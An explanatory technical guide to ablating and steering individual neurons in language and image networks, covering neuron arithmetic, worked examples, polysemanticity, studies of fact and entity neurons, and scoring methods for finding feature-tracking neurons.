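# Ablating and steering individual neurons to control a neural network

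## Neurons, features and the two ways of changing a neuron

A neural network consists of many small numerical units, called neurons, arranged in layers that pass numbers forward from one to the next. Training sets the strengths of the connections between neurons. After training, a researcher can still change the number that a chosen neuron produces while the network runs. Ablation removes the neuron's normal contribution, and steering pushes its output up or down. Neither method requires retraining, and both can be limited to a tiny part of the network. The smallest of the Gemma 3 language models has about 37,000 neurons and the largest about 1.3 million, judging by figures in a forum post by inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*.

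Researchers often ablate or steer neurons to find out how a network works. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 neurons control whether a language model makes a verb agree with its subject, and they changed an intermediate step of a model's reasoning by steering small sets of neurons. Others want to change a network's behaviour for its own sake. *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey of the field by Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022), mentions removing or modifying neurons to reduce a network's bias. Knowledge of how a network works also helps auditors, who look for behaviour that a model's developer did not intend or did not disclose. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron of a finetuned model (one with extra training for a narrower purpose) with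 the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

### What a neuron computes

Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, define a neuron as a single unit that takes in inputs from several other units and outputs one number. In the simplest version the neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice of function is ReLU, which replaces any negative number with zero:

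activation = max(0, w · x + b)

Here x is the list of inputs, w the list of weights and b the bias. The dot means "multiply matching entries and add the results". With weights (1, −1) and no bias, the input (2, 1) gives an activation of 1, while the input (1, 2) gives a sum of −1 and so an activation of 0. Without the nonlinearity, a deep network could do no more than a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum.

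Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each position, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Attention layers move information between positions. MLP layers, also called feed-forward layers, process each position separately through a wide set of neurons. Here, "neuron" means one unit of an MLP layer, and its activation is the single number it produces for a given input at a given position. In a convolutional network, the usual design for images, the corresponding unit is a channel, which applies one detector across the whole image.

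The neurons of early transformers worked like the ReLU neuron above. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried out designs in which each neuron computes two weighted sums of the same input and multiplies them together, usually after putting one of them through a nonlinearity. With model size and computation held equal, the variant known as SwiGLU brought the error on held-out text (measured as log-perplexity, where lower is better) down to 1.636, from 1.677 with ReLU. Shazeer had no explanation and credited "divine benevolence". The design spread anyway. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) names Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use it, and *Prox* (2026) still describes it as the most widely adopted gated design. Anyone who edits neurons in a recent open model will probably meet this formula:

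activation = SiLU(gate · x) × (up · x)

"Gate" and "up" are two lists of weights that belong to the neuron, and x is the rescaled residual stream at that position. SiLU is a smooth variant of ReLU, defined as SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^−z). It is close to z for large positive z and close to zero for large negative z, and in between it dips to about −0.28. So the gate side mostly determines whether the neuron is on, and the up side determines how strongly and with which sign.

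The activation then multiplies a third list of weights, the neuron's output vector, and the layer adds the result to the residual stream. The output of the whole layer is the sum over its neurons, where a stands for an activation and v for an output vector:

layer output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

Training fixes a neuron's output vector, so the input determines only how much of that vector the neuron adds or subtracts. In a model's weight files, the output vectors are usually the columns of the down projection matrix, though they are rows in Shazeer's notation.

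With ReLU, an activation is never negative, but in a gated neuron both the gate sum and the up sum can take either sign. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) notes that the four possible sign combinations sometimes have quite different functions. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that acts only through negative activations. It adds its output vector in reverse, which promotes the word "John", both in text about the password cracker John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of what activates this neuron does not mention John, so such a description can miss what a neuron contributes to the output.

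### A worked example

Take a toy layer with three neurons and a residual stream of only two numbers, currently x = (2, 1). Neuron A has gate weights (1, 0) and up weights (0, 1). Neuron B has (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and neuron C has (−1, 1) and (1, −1). The formula gives:

| Neuron | gate · x | up · x | Activation | Output vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1.76 × 1 = 1.76 | (1, 0.5) | (1.76, 0.88) |
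| B | 1 | −2 | 0.73 × (−2) = −1.46 | (0, 1) | (0, −1.46) |
| C | −1 | 1 | −0.27 × 1 = −0.27 | (1, −1) | (−0.27, 0.27) |

The contributions add up to (1.49, −0.31), and the residual stream becomes (3.49, 0.69). Suppose that later layers treat the first number as evidence that the next word should be French, and the second as evidence that it should be formal. Editing one neuron at a time then has these effects:

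| Edit | Layer output | Residual stream afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1.49, −0.31) | (3.49, 0.69) |
| A set to zero | (−0.27, −1.19) | (1.73, −0.19) |
| A doubled | (3.25, 0.57) | (5.25, 1.57) |
| B set to zero | (1.49, 1.15) | (3.49, 2.15) |
| B doubled | (1.49, −1.77) | (3.49, −0.77) |

Setting A to zero removes (1.76, 0.88) from the stream, which roughly halves the evidence for French. Doubling A adds the same amount and raises that evidence by about half. Both changes also affect formality, because A's output vector has a component in each direction, so there is a side effect even in this three-neuron layer. Neuron B's output vector points towards formality, but its activation is negative, so doubling it makes the text less formal. "Turning a neuron up" is therefore ambiguous unless the sign of its activation is known.

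The effect of zeroing or doubling A also depends on the input. If x were (0, 1), A's gate sum and activation would both be 0, so neither would change anything. Overwriting A's activation with a fixed 1.76 would still add (1.76, 0.88), whether or not the text had anything to do with French. This arithmetic holds only within this layer. Later layers apply their own nonlinearities to the altered stream, so doubling the change to the stream need not double the change in behaviour.

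### Tracking a feature and causing a behaviour

A feature is a property of the input or output that people can name, such as "the text is in French" or "the next word is a plural verb". Ablation means replacing a neuron's activation with a value that carries no information about the current input's features: zero, the neuron's average over many texts, or its activation on some other input. The choice matters when a neuron's usual activation is far from zero, because zero is then an unusual signal. Steering means pushing the activation up or down to strengthen or weaken a behaviour. Both edits normally happen while the model runs and leave the weights unchanged. Ablation to zero can also be made permanent by replacing the neuron's output vector with zeros, which has exactly the same effect as setting its activation to zero on every input.

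A neuron tracks a feature if its activation correlates with the feature, so that it is high when the feature is present and low when it is absent. The neuron causes a behaviour if changing its activation would change the behaviour. Räuker and colleagues give the example of a neuron in an image classifier that responds only to dogs. If the classifier relies on this neuron, ablating it should make the classifier worse at recognising dogs. If ablation has no effect, later layers may barely use the neuron's output, or other neurons may carry the same information. Räuker and colleagues also note that the effect of perturbing one neuron can depend on the context and on which other neurons are perturbed.

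Ablating a single unit can have a very specific effect. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019), an early ablation study on language, set each unit of a network to zero in turn and tested whether the network still matched verbs to their subjects. Ablating unit 776 did significant damage only when the subject was plural, and ablating unit 988 did so only when it was singular. A steering experiment would test whether pushing unit 776 can make the network treat a singular subject as plural. A unit that passes one of these tests can still fail the other.

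### The sentiment neuron

The best-known early case of steering a single unit comes from OpenAI. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network for a month to predict the next byte, roughly the next character, in 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network was an LSTM, an older design than the transformer. An LSTM reads text step by step and carries an internal state from each step to the next. In this network, the state had 4,096 units. The training data had no labels showing which reviews were favourable.

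The team found the sentiment neuron by accident, while testing whether the network's state would make good input for other tasks. They fitted a simple classifier to the 4,096 values that remained after the network had read a review, using an L1 penalty, which drives the weights of unhelpful inputs towards zero. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) reports that the classifier used surprisingly few units, and that one of them was highly predictive by itself. On IMDB film reviews, that unit's final values formed two separate humps, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A cut-off on its value alone classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% using all 4,096 units.

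The evidence so far was correlational. Radford and colleagues then had the network write new reviews while they held the unit at +1 or −1 at every step. At +1 it produced lines like "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 lines like "A waste of time and money." OpenAI described the unit as a "direct dial" for sentiment, but the control was less reliable at the negative end. Every negative sample contained some complaint, but some also contained praise, and one opened with "Great little item." Radford and colleagues suspected the cause was the training data, which had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

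The samples are good evidence that pushing this unit changes the tone of the text, but there is almost no other evidence. The researchers reported neither a score for the samples nor a comparison with other units pushed equally hard. They also did not ablate the unit, so the experiment does not show whether the network needs it to write in a given tone. The classification figures don't show this either, because they measure how much information a classifier can get from the unit, and the rest of the network may use more or less than this one number.

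It is unclear how far the result carries over to other networks. A later version of *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* describes a second network, trained with nearly the same settings, whose best single unit reached 92.42%. Sentiment was again concentrated in one unit, but the researchers had to search for that unit afresh. An LSTM unit also differs from the MLP neurons described above because its value persists from step to step, whereas a transformer computes each MLP activation anew at every position.

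### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Many neurons look less tidy than the sentiment unit. A neuron is polysemantic when it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. In a well-known example, which Cammarata recounts in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Ablating such a neuron to change how the network handles cats would probably also affect how it handles cars. The leading explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by representing them as overlapping activation patterns. For instance, two neurons can hold three features with the patterns (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The overlap causes little interference as long as the features seldom occur together. But setting the first neuron to zero erases the first feature completely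 and weakens the other two, and no edit to a single neuron can affect only one of the three. Anthropic (2023), the company that develops the Claude models, concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) still start from that view in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, but Cammarata now disputes it, as do Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*.

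## Deciding whether a single neuron is the right thing to change

Interpretability researchers largely gave up on single neurons around 2023, for reasons that still matter to anyone planning an edit. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues studied a small transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. According to Cammarata, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, which meant the person rating it couldn't form any hypothesis about what it did. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

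Descriptions of neurons also depend on the choice of texts. To describe a neuron, researchers usually collect the passages that activate it most and look for what those passages have in common. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) showed that a neuron in BERT, an early language model, could seem to encode one simple concept when it actually encoded something far more complex. This was partly because common text collections cover only narrow slices of possible English sentences. So someone who picks a neuron to change based on its behaviour on news articles may know little about what it does in source code or chat.

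Recalling a fact also seems to use many neurons at once, so there may be no single neuron to edit. Researchers suspected that the same concept is represented differently from layer to layer, which would make it hard to tell what a neuron's output stands for in later layers.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), however, found that some broad features, such as "this is Python code", seemed to have their own neurons, mostly in the middle layers. The first quarter of the layers appeared to use much more superposition than the rest. As models got larger, some features gained dedicated neurons, others split into finer features, and many either stayed the same or appeared and disappeared with no clear pattern.

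### Why one neuron would do several jobs

Polysemanticity is an observation, and superposition is only one possible explanation of it. Bricken and colleagues give a small example in which a neuron takes on two jobs without any superposition. Suppose a network has a single neuron that is either on or off, and there are four equally common features, A, B, C and D, which never occur together. Each one calls for a different next token. If the neuron turns on only for A, the network gets A right every time and has to guess among three tokens otherwise. Its average loss (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right token) is:

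¼ × 0 + ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82

If the neuron turns on for both A and B, the network always has to guess between two tokens:

ln 2 ≈ 0.69

The second loss is lower, so training favours the neuron with two meanings. Bricken and colleagues trained language models to use very few neurons at a time, including models in which only one neuron could be active, but the neurons were still hard to interpret. They concluded that this approach would not give each neuron a single meaning.

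Why a neuron combines particular jobs affects which side effects an editor should expect. In this toy example, A would pair just as well with C or D, so knowing one of the neuron's jobs doesn't help predict the other. The same is true of superposition, because the network combines features that rarely interfere, whether or not they are related.

Cammarata thinks that most polysemantic neurons form differently, through what the essay calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts to detect things related to what it already detects. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would probably call the neuron polysemantic. If most neurons are like this, ablating one should mainly affect things closely related to the target, and an editor can guess in advance where to look for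 damage.

Part of Cammarata's evidence comes from InceptionV1, the image network that supplied the early examples of superposition. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were interpretable. Changing the architecture, with the same model size and training data, made 99–100% of them interpretable. Smaller versions of the network had coarser neurons, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, but these neurons did not mix unrelated things. This is good evidence that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. Language models have to represent far more features, so it is less clear how well this result applies to them.

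Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position between the two, arguing that transformers compress features into overlapping directions in the residual stream but not in their MLP neurons. One reason is that superposition everywhere would create too much interference noise. Another is that the residual stream needs compression much more. If Linsefors is right, a neuron's activation could have one clear meaning while its output vector still overlaps with the directions of other features. Someone editing the neuron would then know what it responds to but could still cause side effects in later layers.

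### How readable are neurons now?

Cammarata's best-known figure comes from preliminary audits of the open language model Qwen3-32B. It puts the share of neuron poles with a single main job at about 90%, though many of these also have minor uses connected to that job. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation. About 7% of poles have two related jobs, and Cammarata doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

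The figure does not mean that 90% of neurons do only one thing. A neuron that uses both signs can have a different function for each, and zeroing it removes both functions. The count also depends on how weak an activation the researcher includes. For example, a neuron that fires strongly for the Titanic fires weakly for other voyages and for steam engines. Cammarata acknowledges all this, calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns against relying too heavily on the number.

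Tigges and colleagues, who work with Cammarata at the interpretability company Goodfire, ran more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Its layers contain many small MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. On every token, they kept the strongest 7.8% of activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. This raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

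They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron they studied and checked the descriptions in several ways. In one check, a judge model given only the description could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because a neuron for Colorado will seldom fire on a random passage, so even a vague description would score well. Someone deciding whether to edit that neuron needs to know whether it also fires for Wyoming.

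In one of the other, harder checks, the researchers replaced a neuron's activations with values simulated from its description. This undid 73% of the restorable damage from ablating the neuron, though only for strong activations. The agents could also use a description to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. They probably could not have done that with a description that merely summarised the original passages. Tigges and colleagues still accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

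All of these results depend on the texts the researchers used, as the BERT results did. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) lists inputs that might give worse results, including gibberish, system prompts, jailbreaks and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. testingthewaters asks for tests on these inputs but doesn't report any. Such tests matter because people often edit models to change how they behave on unusual inputs.

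*DUNE* (2026) describes neurons with more mixed responses in the smallest Gemma 3 model, which has 270 million parameters. One neuron in layer 16 responds to both web styling code and conversational prose, and another responds to chemical, biological and software-related passages. A third responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose, yet it scored 0.93 on an automatic test of interpretability. So a high score doesn't guarantee that a neuron responds to only one kind of text. These are only three neurons from one small model, though, and Cammarata looked at much larger models.

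### More neurons per token in larger models

Goodfire's sparsity figures come from one model. The forum post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by inneratom-ai, repeats the measurement on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. It fixes the allowed rise in loss at Goodfire's 2.9% and asks how many neurons a model has to keep on each token. In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons in total, so the number it needs goes up about twentyfold. The same happens in all four families of dense models, which are models without experts:

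| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Goodfire's own model also looks less sparse under a stricter count. It has a shared expert that is active on every token, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. When inneratom-ai included this expert, the share of active neurons kept rose from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together lowered the share needed to 12%.

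An expert's neurons look unusually selective, with their strongest activations falling on few distinct tokens, but only among the tokens that the router sends to that expert. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from sorting the tokens. It is unclear whether this also holds for Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

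Despite its title, the post doesn't contradict the 90% estimate, because it counts neurons without testing whether each one has a clear role. (inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test that.) The counts also cover everything a model needs to predict the next token, including grammar, topic and format, so they don't show how many neurons a particular feature needs. For someone editing a model, they mainly suggest that any one neuron in a large model works alongside many others. Single-neuron edits might therefore have less effect as models grow, but the counts don't establish this.

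### What a neuron adds to the output

Most earlier researchers studied what makes a neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap, whose study at Anthropic found the "John" neuron described earlier, also studied what neurons add to the residual stream. They used the J-lens, a tool that translates an output vector into words the model might later produce. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them, which weakens the concern that each layer encodes concepts differently.

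The 1% figure is compatible with neurons that fire on many unrelated inputs. The "John" neuron adds only one concept, so it counts as clean by this study's standard. But ablating it to stop a model from naming the password cracker John the Ripper will also remove some of the model's support for the right answer about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An editor can read the output vector to see what the neuron will add or subtract, but still has to find out which inputs make it fire.

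### Why a readable neuron can be a poor control

A neuron can have a correct description and still be nearly useless for an edit because it has too little influence. Suppose the model's score for the right answer is 4 points ahead of the nearest rival, and 20 neurons each add 0.3 points to that lead. Setting one of them to zero cuts the lead to 3.7, which leaves the answer the same, and changing the answer this way would take 14 of them. Changing it with one neuron would require setting that neuron's activation to more than twelve times its usual size, with the sign reversed, which is probably far outside the range in which anyone has checked its description.

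Facts in real models look much like this. According to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), Shone and Dunlap had to remove between 44 and 273 neurons per fact to break 15 of the 18 facts they tested. The probability of the right answer fell gradually as they removed more. The neurons were readable, since they generally represented concepts related to the fact, but no handful of them was decisive.

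Even successfully removing a fact may not give the result an editor wants. When Shone and Dunlap altered the neurons involved in recalling who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model answered Borges instead of García Márquez. The edit broke the fact but left the idea of a great Latin American writer intact, so it would have failed an editor who wanted the model to say that it didn't know.

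Other components can also start to compensate when a neuron is ablated. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes interpretable truth detectors that normally do nothing or push against the model's verdict, but begin to contribute to it when a core neuron is ablated. They contribute more as the ablation gets stronger. Ablating a core neuron can therefore change the output less than expected, even if the neuron matters a great deal in normal use.

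Changing a group of neurons avoids some of the limits of changing just one. In a demonstration by Goodfire, Qwen3-32B answered a Lion King riddle with "Scar". After the researchers removed a group of 18 "Lion King" neurons, it answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left that probability at 0.91.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested how much of such a group is necessary, using similar riddles on three smaller models. Each riddle takes two steps, such as from *The Lion King* to Simba and then from Simba to Scar. Yavuz selected 12 neurons per riddle and gave them the activations they have when the question is only about the first step. This changed which of the two answers the model scored higher in 28 of 32 cases, while doing the same to 12 random neurons never did. Yavuz then tried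 every subset of the 12.

A few neurons were often enough. For the Lion King riddle, the smallest subset that worked had 4, 7 or 8 neurons, depending on the model. In 8 of the 28 cases, a single neuron was enough. These subsets are far smaller than the 44 to 273 neurons above, but the edit was also different. Copying in activations from the first step pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer, whereas removing neurons only takes away support for the right one.

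In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer, so neither subset can be called the place where the model stores it. This happened more often when the right answer had a small lead (13 of 15 cases) than when it had a large one (4 of 13). Yavuz chose the cutoff between small and large leads after seeing some of the results, so the difference needs confirmation, though we would expect it from the arithmetic above.

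The study also suggests that neurons can strongly affect an answer without encoding anything specific to it. In Qwen3-0.6B, zeroing 12 selected neurons reduced the right answer's lead on questions about capital cities by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But when Yavuz gave the 12 neurons the values they take on questions about other capitals, almost nothing changed, because their activations were nearly the same for every question. The model depends on this constant signal, which apparently isn't specific to any one capital. Changing these neurons to alter the answer about Paris would therefore damage the answers about all the other capitals too.

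### A case where one neuron is often enough

Well-known people and places are the best candidates so far for single-neuron edits. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for "entity cells", neurons that respond strongly to one person, place or organisation whatever the text says about it. In Qwen2.5-7B, they picked the top neuron for each of 200 popular entities. Multiplying the activation of the Obama neuron by −3 cut the model's score for recalling facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score for Trump was still 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a test for this kind of selective effect.

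The researchers treat this as evidence that the neurons are necessary for recall, which overstates the result a little. Multiplying by −3 removes the neuron's contribution and then adds a reversed one three times as large. The reversed signal could disrupt later layers even if the model would have worked well without the neuron. This may not matter much to someone editing the model, since they can use the neuron to control recall either way.

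They also tried the opposite edit. They replaced the name in a question with the letter X, put an average entity's representation in its place, and activated the chosen neuron. On questions the model could answer when given the real name, a correct answer was then among its five most likely next tokens 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they activated a different entity's neuron or none. One neuron was enough for 41 of 79 entities, and using several raised this only to 42. The researchers tuned the activation strength separately for each entity, so a fixed strength would probably do worse.

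Surprisingly, for 99% of the entities, the top neuron was in the first six of the model's 28 layers, the part of the network where *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* inferred the most superposition. The result may be partly specific to this model. Yona and colleagues found similar candidates in six other models, but editing them had weaker and less consistent effects.

### Choosing between one neuron, a group and neither

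Whether a single neuron is the right thing to change depends as much on the purpose of the edit as on the feature. A single neuron can be enough to push a model towards something, even if many others do the same job, because the editor can raise its activation well above normal. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons chosen without any labelled examples steer a model about as well as trained methods do. To remove something, the editor also has to deal with the other neurons that support it.

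A single neuron is worth trying first if it ranks highest for many different ways of expressing the feature. The Obama neuron did so for most misspellings and rephrasings of the name, and Yona and colleagues saw similar stability with acronyms and other languages. The neuron's output should promote what the editor wants to change, and the change should be acceptable in every context where the neuron fires strongly. The "John" neuron fails this last condition for most purposes. If changing the next few neurons as well makes almost no difference, that suggests one neuron is enough. Popular entities often meet these conditions, and broad properties such as "this is Python code" may too.

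A group of neurons is the better choice when each neuron has a small effect, the effects build up steadily, and most of the neurons have descriptions that fit the feature. Individual facts usually follow this pattern, and so does grammar, judging by the roughly 100 neurons that control subject–verb agreement in the study by Arora and colleagues. The model's confidence roughly indicates how large the group has to be. It also helps to decide early whether the edit is for one question or a whole class of them, because Yavuz's groups kept their effect when the same riddle was reworded but were much weaker on other riddles.

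Sometimes neither a single neuron nor a group will work. One bad sign is that setting the neurons to zero changes the model's behaviour, but giving them values from inputs without the feature does not, as with the capital cities. Another is that the description of what the neurons do stops fitting on the kind of text where the edit has to work. A third is that the group has to keep growing, and the damage to other behaviour grows as fast as the intended effect. Directions in the residual stream or features from a separately trained model may then work better, though they have problems of their own. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* requires a good unit to describe a model's activity accurately and stay clear when the text changes, and finds that neither neurons nor learned features fully do both.

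## Finding neurons that track the feature

Someone who wants to change how a model handles French has to find the relevant neurons among several hundred thousand. The usual way is to run the model on texts with and without the feature, record the activations, and score each neuron by how closely it tracks the feature. The next step is to test whether the highest-scoring neurons affect the model's behaviour. Common scores measure different things, so two of them can produce quite different lists of neurons for the same feature.

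### Difference in mean activation

The simplest score compares a neuron's average activation on the two sets of texts:

score = |mean with the feature − mean without it| × length of the output vector

The score multiplies the difference in mean activation by the length of the neuron's output vector because activations have no common scale across neurons. Suppose one neuron averages 2.0 on French text and 1.5 on English text, and its output vector has length 1. Its score is 0.5. Another neuron averages 0.3 on French and 0 on English, with an output vector of length 3, so its score is 0.9. The second neuron scores higher because its contribution to the residual stream changes more, even though its activation changes less.

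This score tends to favour neurons with large, noisy activations. A neuron that averages 101 on French and 100 on English scores higher than both neurons above if its output vector has length 1, even if its activation routinely varies by 20 in either direction. Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026), who tried to make Hindi or Spanish a model's default language, divide the difference by the sum of the two standard deviations. They rank features from an autoencoder because they consider single neurons too mixed to edit reliably, but the formula also works for neurons. It gives the noisy neuron a score of 1/40, or 0.025. However, this formula can favour a neuron whose activation is consistent but too small to matter.

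Averaging activations can also miss a gated neuron that takes both positive and negative values. If its activation is +1 on half of the French tokens and −1 on the other half, its mean is zero. Scoring the positive and negative activations separately avoids this.

### Treating each neuron as a classifier

Another approach is to ask how well someone could recognise the feature from one neuron's activation alone. The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which has a simple interpretation:

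AUROC = probability that a random text with the feature activates the neuron more than a random text without it

Ties count as half. A value of 1 means the neuron separates the two sets perfectly, 0 means it separates them perfectly in the opposite direction, and 0.5 means it doesn't help tell them apart.

AUROC can be misleading for rare features. Suppose 100 tokens out of 10,000 have the feature, and an on/off neuron fires on 90 of them and on 5% of the other 9,900. Its AUROC is about 0.93, which is high, but only 15% of the 585 tokens it fires on have the feature. An editor who doubled its activation would mostly change unrelated text. Average precision reveals this problem. It is calculated by sorting the tokens from highest to lowest activation, recording the share of tokens so far that have the feature each time one with the feature comes up, and averaging those shares. Neither measure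 accounts for the size of the activations.

A neuron's false positives and false negatives also help identify what it tracks. According to *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, a neuron that fires on nearly all French text but also on much other text is either polysemantic or tracks something broader than French. One that fires only on French text but stays inactive on much of it may track something narrower, such as French nouns.

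Sparse probing extends the idea to small groups by training a classifier that may use at most k neurons. Testing every group is difficult because there are so many: a layer of 12,288 neurons contains about 75 million pairs. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* therefore first narrows the search to the neurons with the largest mean differences. One of its methods then fits a classifier, drops the neurons with the smallest weights, and repeats. Another uses an optimisation solver that can prove it has found the best group, but this is feasible only when k is small. Finding the best single neuron takes less computation. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), which looks for interpretable neurons in models of tabular data, fits a separate one-variable classifier to each neuron and picks the neuron with the best fit.

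A sparse probe can leave out neurons that track the feature. If two neurons carry the same information, using both doesn't make the probe more accurate, so it may select only one. This may not matter for steering, but it matters for ablation because the omitted neuron can sustain the behaviour after the selected one is ablated.

### Entropy of firing rates

When a feature has several alternatives, such as the language of a text, an editor can look for neurons that fire for only one or two of them. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, measured how often each neuron fires in each language and computed the entropy of those rates. If p₁ to pₙ are the firing rates in n languages, then:

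qₖ = pₖ / (p₁ + … + pₙ)

entropy = −(q₁ ln q₁ + … + qₙ ln qₙ)

Low entropy means that the firing is concentrated in few languages. For a neuron with rates of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, which already add up to 1, the sum is:

−(0.9 ln 0.9 + 2 × 0.05 ln 0.05) ≈ 0.09 + 0.30 = 0.39

If the three rates are equal, each q is 1/3 and the entropy is ln 3 (about 1.10), the highest possible value for three languages.

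Rates of 0.009, 0.0005 and 0.0005 also give an entropy of 0.39, because dividing by the total removes the overall level. A neuron that almost never fires can therefore look highly specific. To exclude such neurons, Tang and colleagues took the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy and kept only those that reached a minimum firing rate in at least one language. In the largest model, LLaMA-2 70B, the minimum was 0.515, so each chosen neuron fires on more than half of the tokens in some language. They counted a neuron as firing whenever its gate side was positive, so the score doesn't depend on the strength or sign of the activation. That may be an advantage here, since a variant based on average activations caused more interference between languages.

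The method needs a lot of text. Tang and colleagues used 100 million tokens of Wikipedia per language, and ended up with about 23,000 neurons out of 2.29 million in LLaMA-2 70B. They then set one language's neurons to zero at a time and had GPT-4 rate the model's answers to open-ended questions from 1 to 10:

| Language | No edit | Random neurons off | Its own neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 4.30 | 4.18 | 2.46 |
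| French | 4.19 | 4.22 | 2.50 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 3.35 | 2.01 |
| Vietnamese | 3.70 | 3.53 | 2.74 |
| Indonesian | 4.16 | 4.42 | 2.84 |
| Japanese | 2.86 | 2.99 | 1.84 |

When the neurons for Simplified Chinese were switched off, the model answered a Chinese question in a jumble of Traditional characters and English. The comparison with random neurons makes this fairly strong evidence that the chosen neurons matter. But neurons chosen for one language can also affect others. Switching off the Spanish neurons lowered the French score to 2.57, almost as far as switching off the French ones did. Chinese and Japanese shared about a quarter of their neurons, and switching off either language's neurons reduced performance in the other.

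Only 836 neurons counted as specific to English, compared with roughly 5,000 to 6,000 for each other language. Tang and colleagues suspect that the dominant language in training needs fewer neurons of its own. Alternatively, the model may use its English neurons for other languages too, which would make those neurons' entropy too high for this method to select them.

In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) got a much less encouraging result with the same score on LLaMA-2 7B. Switching off the English neurons left accuracy on an English knowledge test unchanged at 45.8%, while switching off random neurons lowered it to 42.5%. Switching off the Vietnamese neurons slightly raised accuracy on a Vietnamese reading test, from 37.2% to 38.3%. They conclude that a neuron can be active in a language without being necessary for it.

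The two studies may not conflict. Tang and colleagues saw an effect in the 7B model, but they measured how well it predicted running text. Le and Li used multiple-choice tests, where the model has to understand the question but only has to produce a letter. Neurons that help it write Vietnamese may not matter much on those tests.

### Gradient attribution

Attribution estimates how much each neuron contributed to a particular output. The editor first chooses a number m that measures the behaviour, such as the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is". Then, for each neuron:

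attribution = (a − a′) × (slope of m as a changes)

Here, a is the neuron's activation on the real input and a′ is its activation on a contrasting input, such as the same sentence with a singular subject. A backward pass, which works through the network from output to input, gives the slopes for all neurons at once. Ablating each neuron separately would be more direct, but in LLaMA-2 7B it would take about 352,000 runs per example.

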